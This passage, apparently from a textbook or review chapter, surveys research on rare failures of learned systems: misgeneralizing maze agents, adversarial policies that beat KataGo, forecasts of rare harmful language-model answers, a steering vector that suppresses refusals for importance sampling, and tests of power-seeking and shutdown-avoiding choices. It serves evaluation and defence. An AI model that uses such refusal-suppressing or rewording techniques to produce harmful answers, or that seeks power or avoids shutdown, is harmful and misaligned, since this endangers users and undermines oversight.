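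Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The reward never distinguished colour from shape, so it couldn't determine which one the agent would follow.

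The value estimates can be wrong in a different way from the policy. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, and in CoinRun the two learned different substitutes for the coin. The policy moved right, while the value estimates depended on the agent's location, so the value function alone would not have revealed what the policy would do.

### Superhuman Go programs and adversarial opponents

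An opponent can also lead a system into states that it rarely reached in training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Perfect play would win at least half of its games against any opponent, averaged over both colours, so KataGo's average score was at least 0.47 below that of perfect play, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

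The attacking program is a weak player that loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to such rings. The same attack beat other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts can carry it out without computer help.

KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Against a fixed opponent, Go is an MDP, and a new opponent changes the transition probabilities. KataGo had proved excellent in the positions it reached in self-play, but the attack leads to positions where its estimates are badly wrong, and KataGo acts on those estimates.

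Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added attack positions to its self-play training, in 0.08% of games at first and later in a few tenths of a percent. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, to see whether the type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

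| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker | Ring | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | Ring | 81% | 512 |
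| Transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

All of these defenders except the transformer were superhuman with as few as 64 visits. A new attack, the gift attack, induces KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. A rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from taking stones back. Training that attacker took only 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The defences had some effect. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's computing power and won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but its training levelled off at a 4% win rate when the defender used 4,096. Each defender also quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. But the defenders remained vulnerable to new versions of the ring attack that humans find no harder to answer than the original.

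Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, but that covering all possible attacks is hard. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They suggest finding attacks faster, or training a system against a wider range of opponents than copies of itself. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, they suspect that self-play is part of the cause of the vulnerability.

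### Forecasting the worst behaviour of a language model

A safety evaluation of a language model typically contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while a widely used model answers billions a day, so rare failures may appear only in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

A model's answers are partly random, so even a request that it normally refuses may have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. This probability contains more information than a single answer, which is either harmful or not. Jones and colleagues measure it for every request in the evaluation and look at how quickly the highest values rise. If p is the probability for one request, its score is

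ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which increases with p. They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is a straight line in ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

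On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p has shrunk to two thirds of its value, and the forecast multiplies it by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in requests.

| One request in | Has a probability of at least | Basis |
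|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Evaluation |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Evaluation |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

Small probabilities also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 independent requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From evaluations of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. They also had models answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many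 different instructions from developers. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

The forecast accounts for the different number of requests in evaluation and deployment, but it assumes that both sets come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that people may start using the model for new purposes, and that attackers may adapt their requests to it. The Go attackers adapted in this way. Even without such changes, the ten highest scores may not reach far enough into the tail to show its shape.

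### The risk of a single request

Most of the misuse tests by Jones and colleagues used the probability of a single harmful sentence, which is easy to compute. But a harmful answer can take many forms, and estimating their total probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' training, and counted the requests that received at least one harmful answer.

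| Model | One most-likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how probable it is under the original model, relative to the unsafe one. They also mix in the original model so that every answer it could give remains possible. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of harmful answers of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only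 a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

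They could still predict the risk for a collection of requests. If a share F of requests has a probability of harm no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a higher probability is 1 − Fⁿ. Predictions from 30% of the reworded requests closely matched the results on the other 70%. But the split was random, so most original requests probably had rewordings in both parts, which makes this an easy test of predictions for new requests. The method also needs access to the model's weights and another model to judge which answers are harmful.

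### Training a model for predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine the forecast of Jones and colleagues when the evaluation lacks a rare kind of request. The line used for the forecast then describes only the common kinds, so the forecast can be far too low. A curved tail also causes errors in either direction, and random sampling always adds some noise.

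Researchers measured the probability that a model begins its answer with an offensive word, using real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven language models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, so a shared distribution is not enough by itself. The evaluation sample must also be large enough to include the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures.

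Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error when forecasting from the evaluation set to the deployment set. This training could make failures more predictable by making them more likely. In one run, the forecast error fell sharply, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a task's risk.

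One of Schwarzer and Niekum's tests measures performance loss directly. An agent has to reach a goal in a grid, and its risk score for each layout is its expected loss there. Only about 0.15% of layouts contain traps, so an evaluation of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none, while a deployment of 1,920 has a 94% chance of including at least one. After training with their method, the squared forecast error on new layouts fell by a factor of 14, and the largest loss fell by more than two-thirds. Ordinary training for higher return reduced the forecast error just as much. When they also corrected each forecast for its typical error on the training tasks, the squared error fell by a factor of 52 with their method and 26 with ordinary training.

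The advantage was larger for a language model that had to keep a password secret. The method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while directly training the model not to leak the password reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods made leaks far less likely. To check that the model hadn't learned to leak the password later in its answer instead, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer answers from a larger version of the model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

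This kind of training requires examples of the rare tasks. It worked about as well when evaluation and deployment tasks came from different distributions, but only because tasks from both were available in training. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ greatly in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. For example, a type of request that occurs once in a billion hardly changes the distribution, but a deployment of ten billion requests will include about ten of that type.

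### Driverless cars

Waymo's own safety analyses have found that its driverless cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard, and Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country but continued to drive on city streets. A car can enter a construction zone without hurting anyone, so these incidents need not affect the injury crash rate. The case illustrates how a system with a good average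 can repeatedly make mistakes in a rare situation, but it does not test the theorems, because crash rates and incident reports measure neither a value error nor a return gap.
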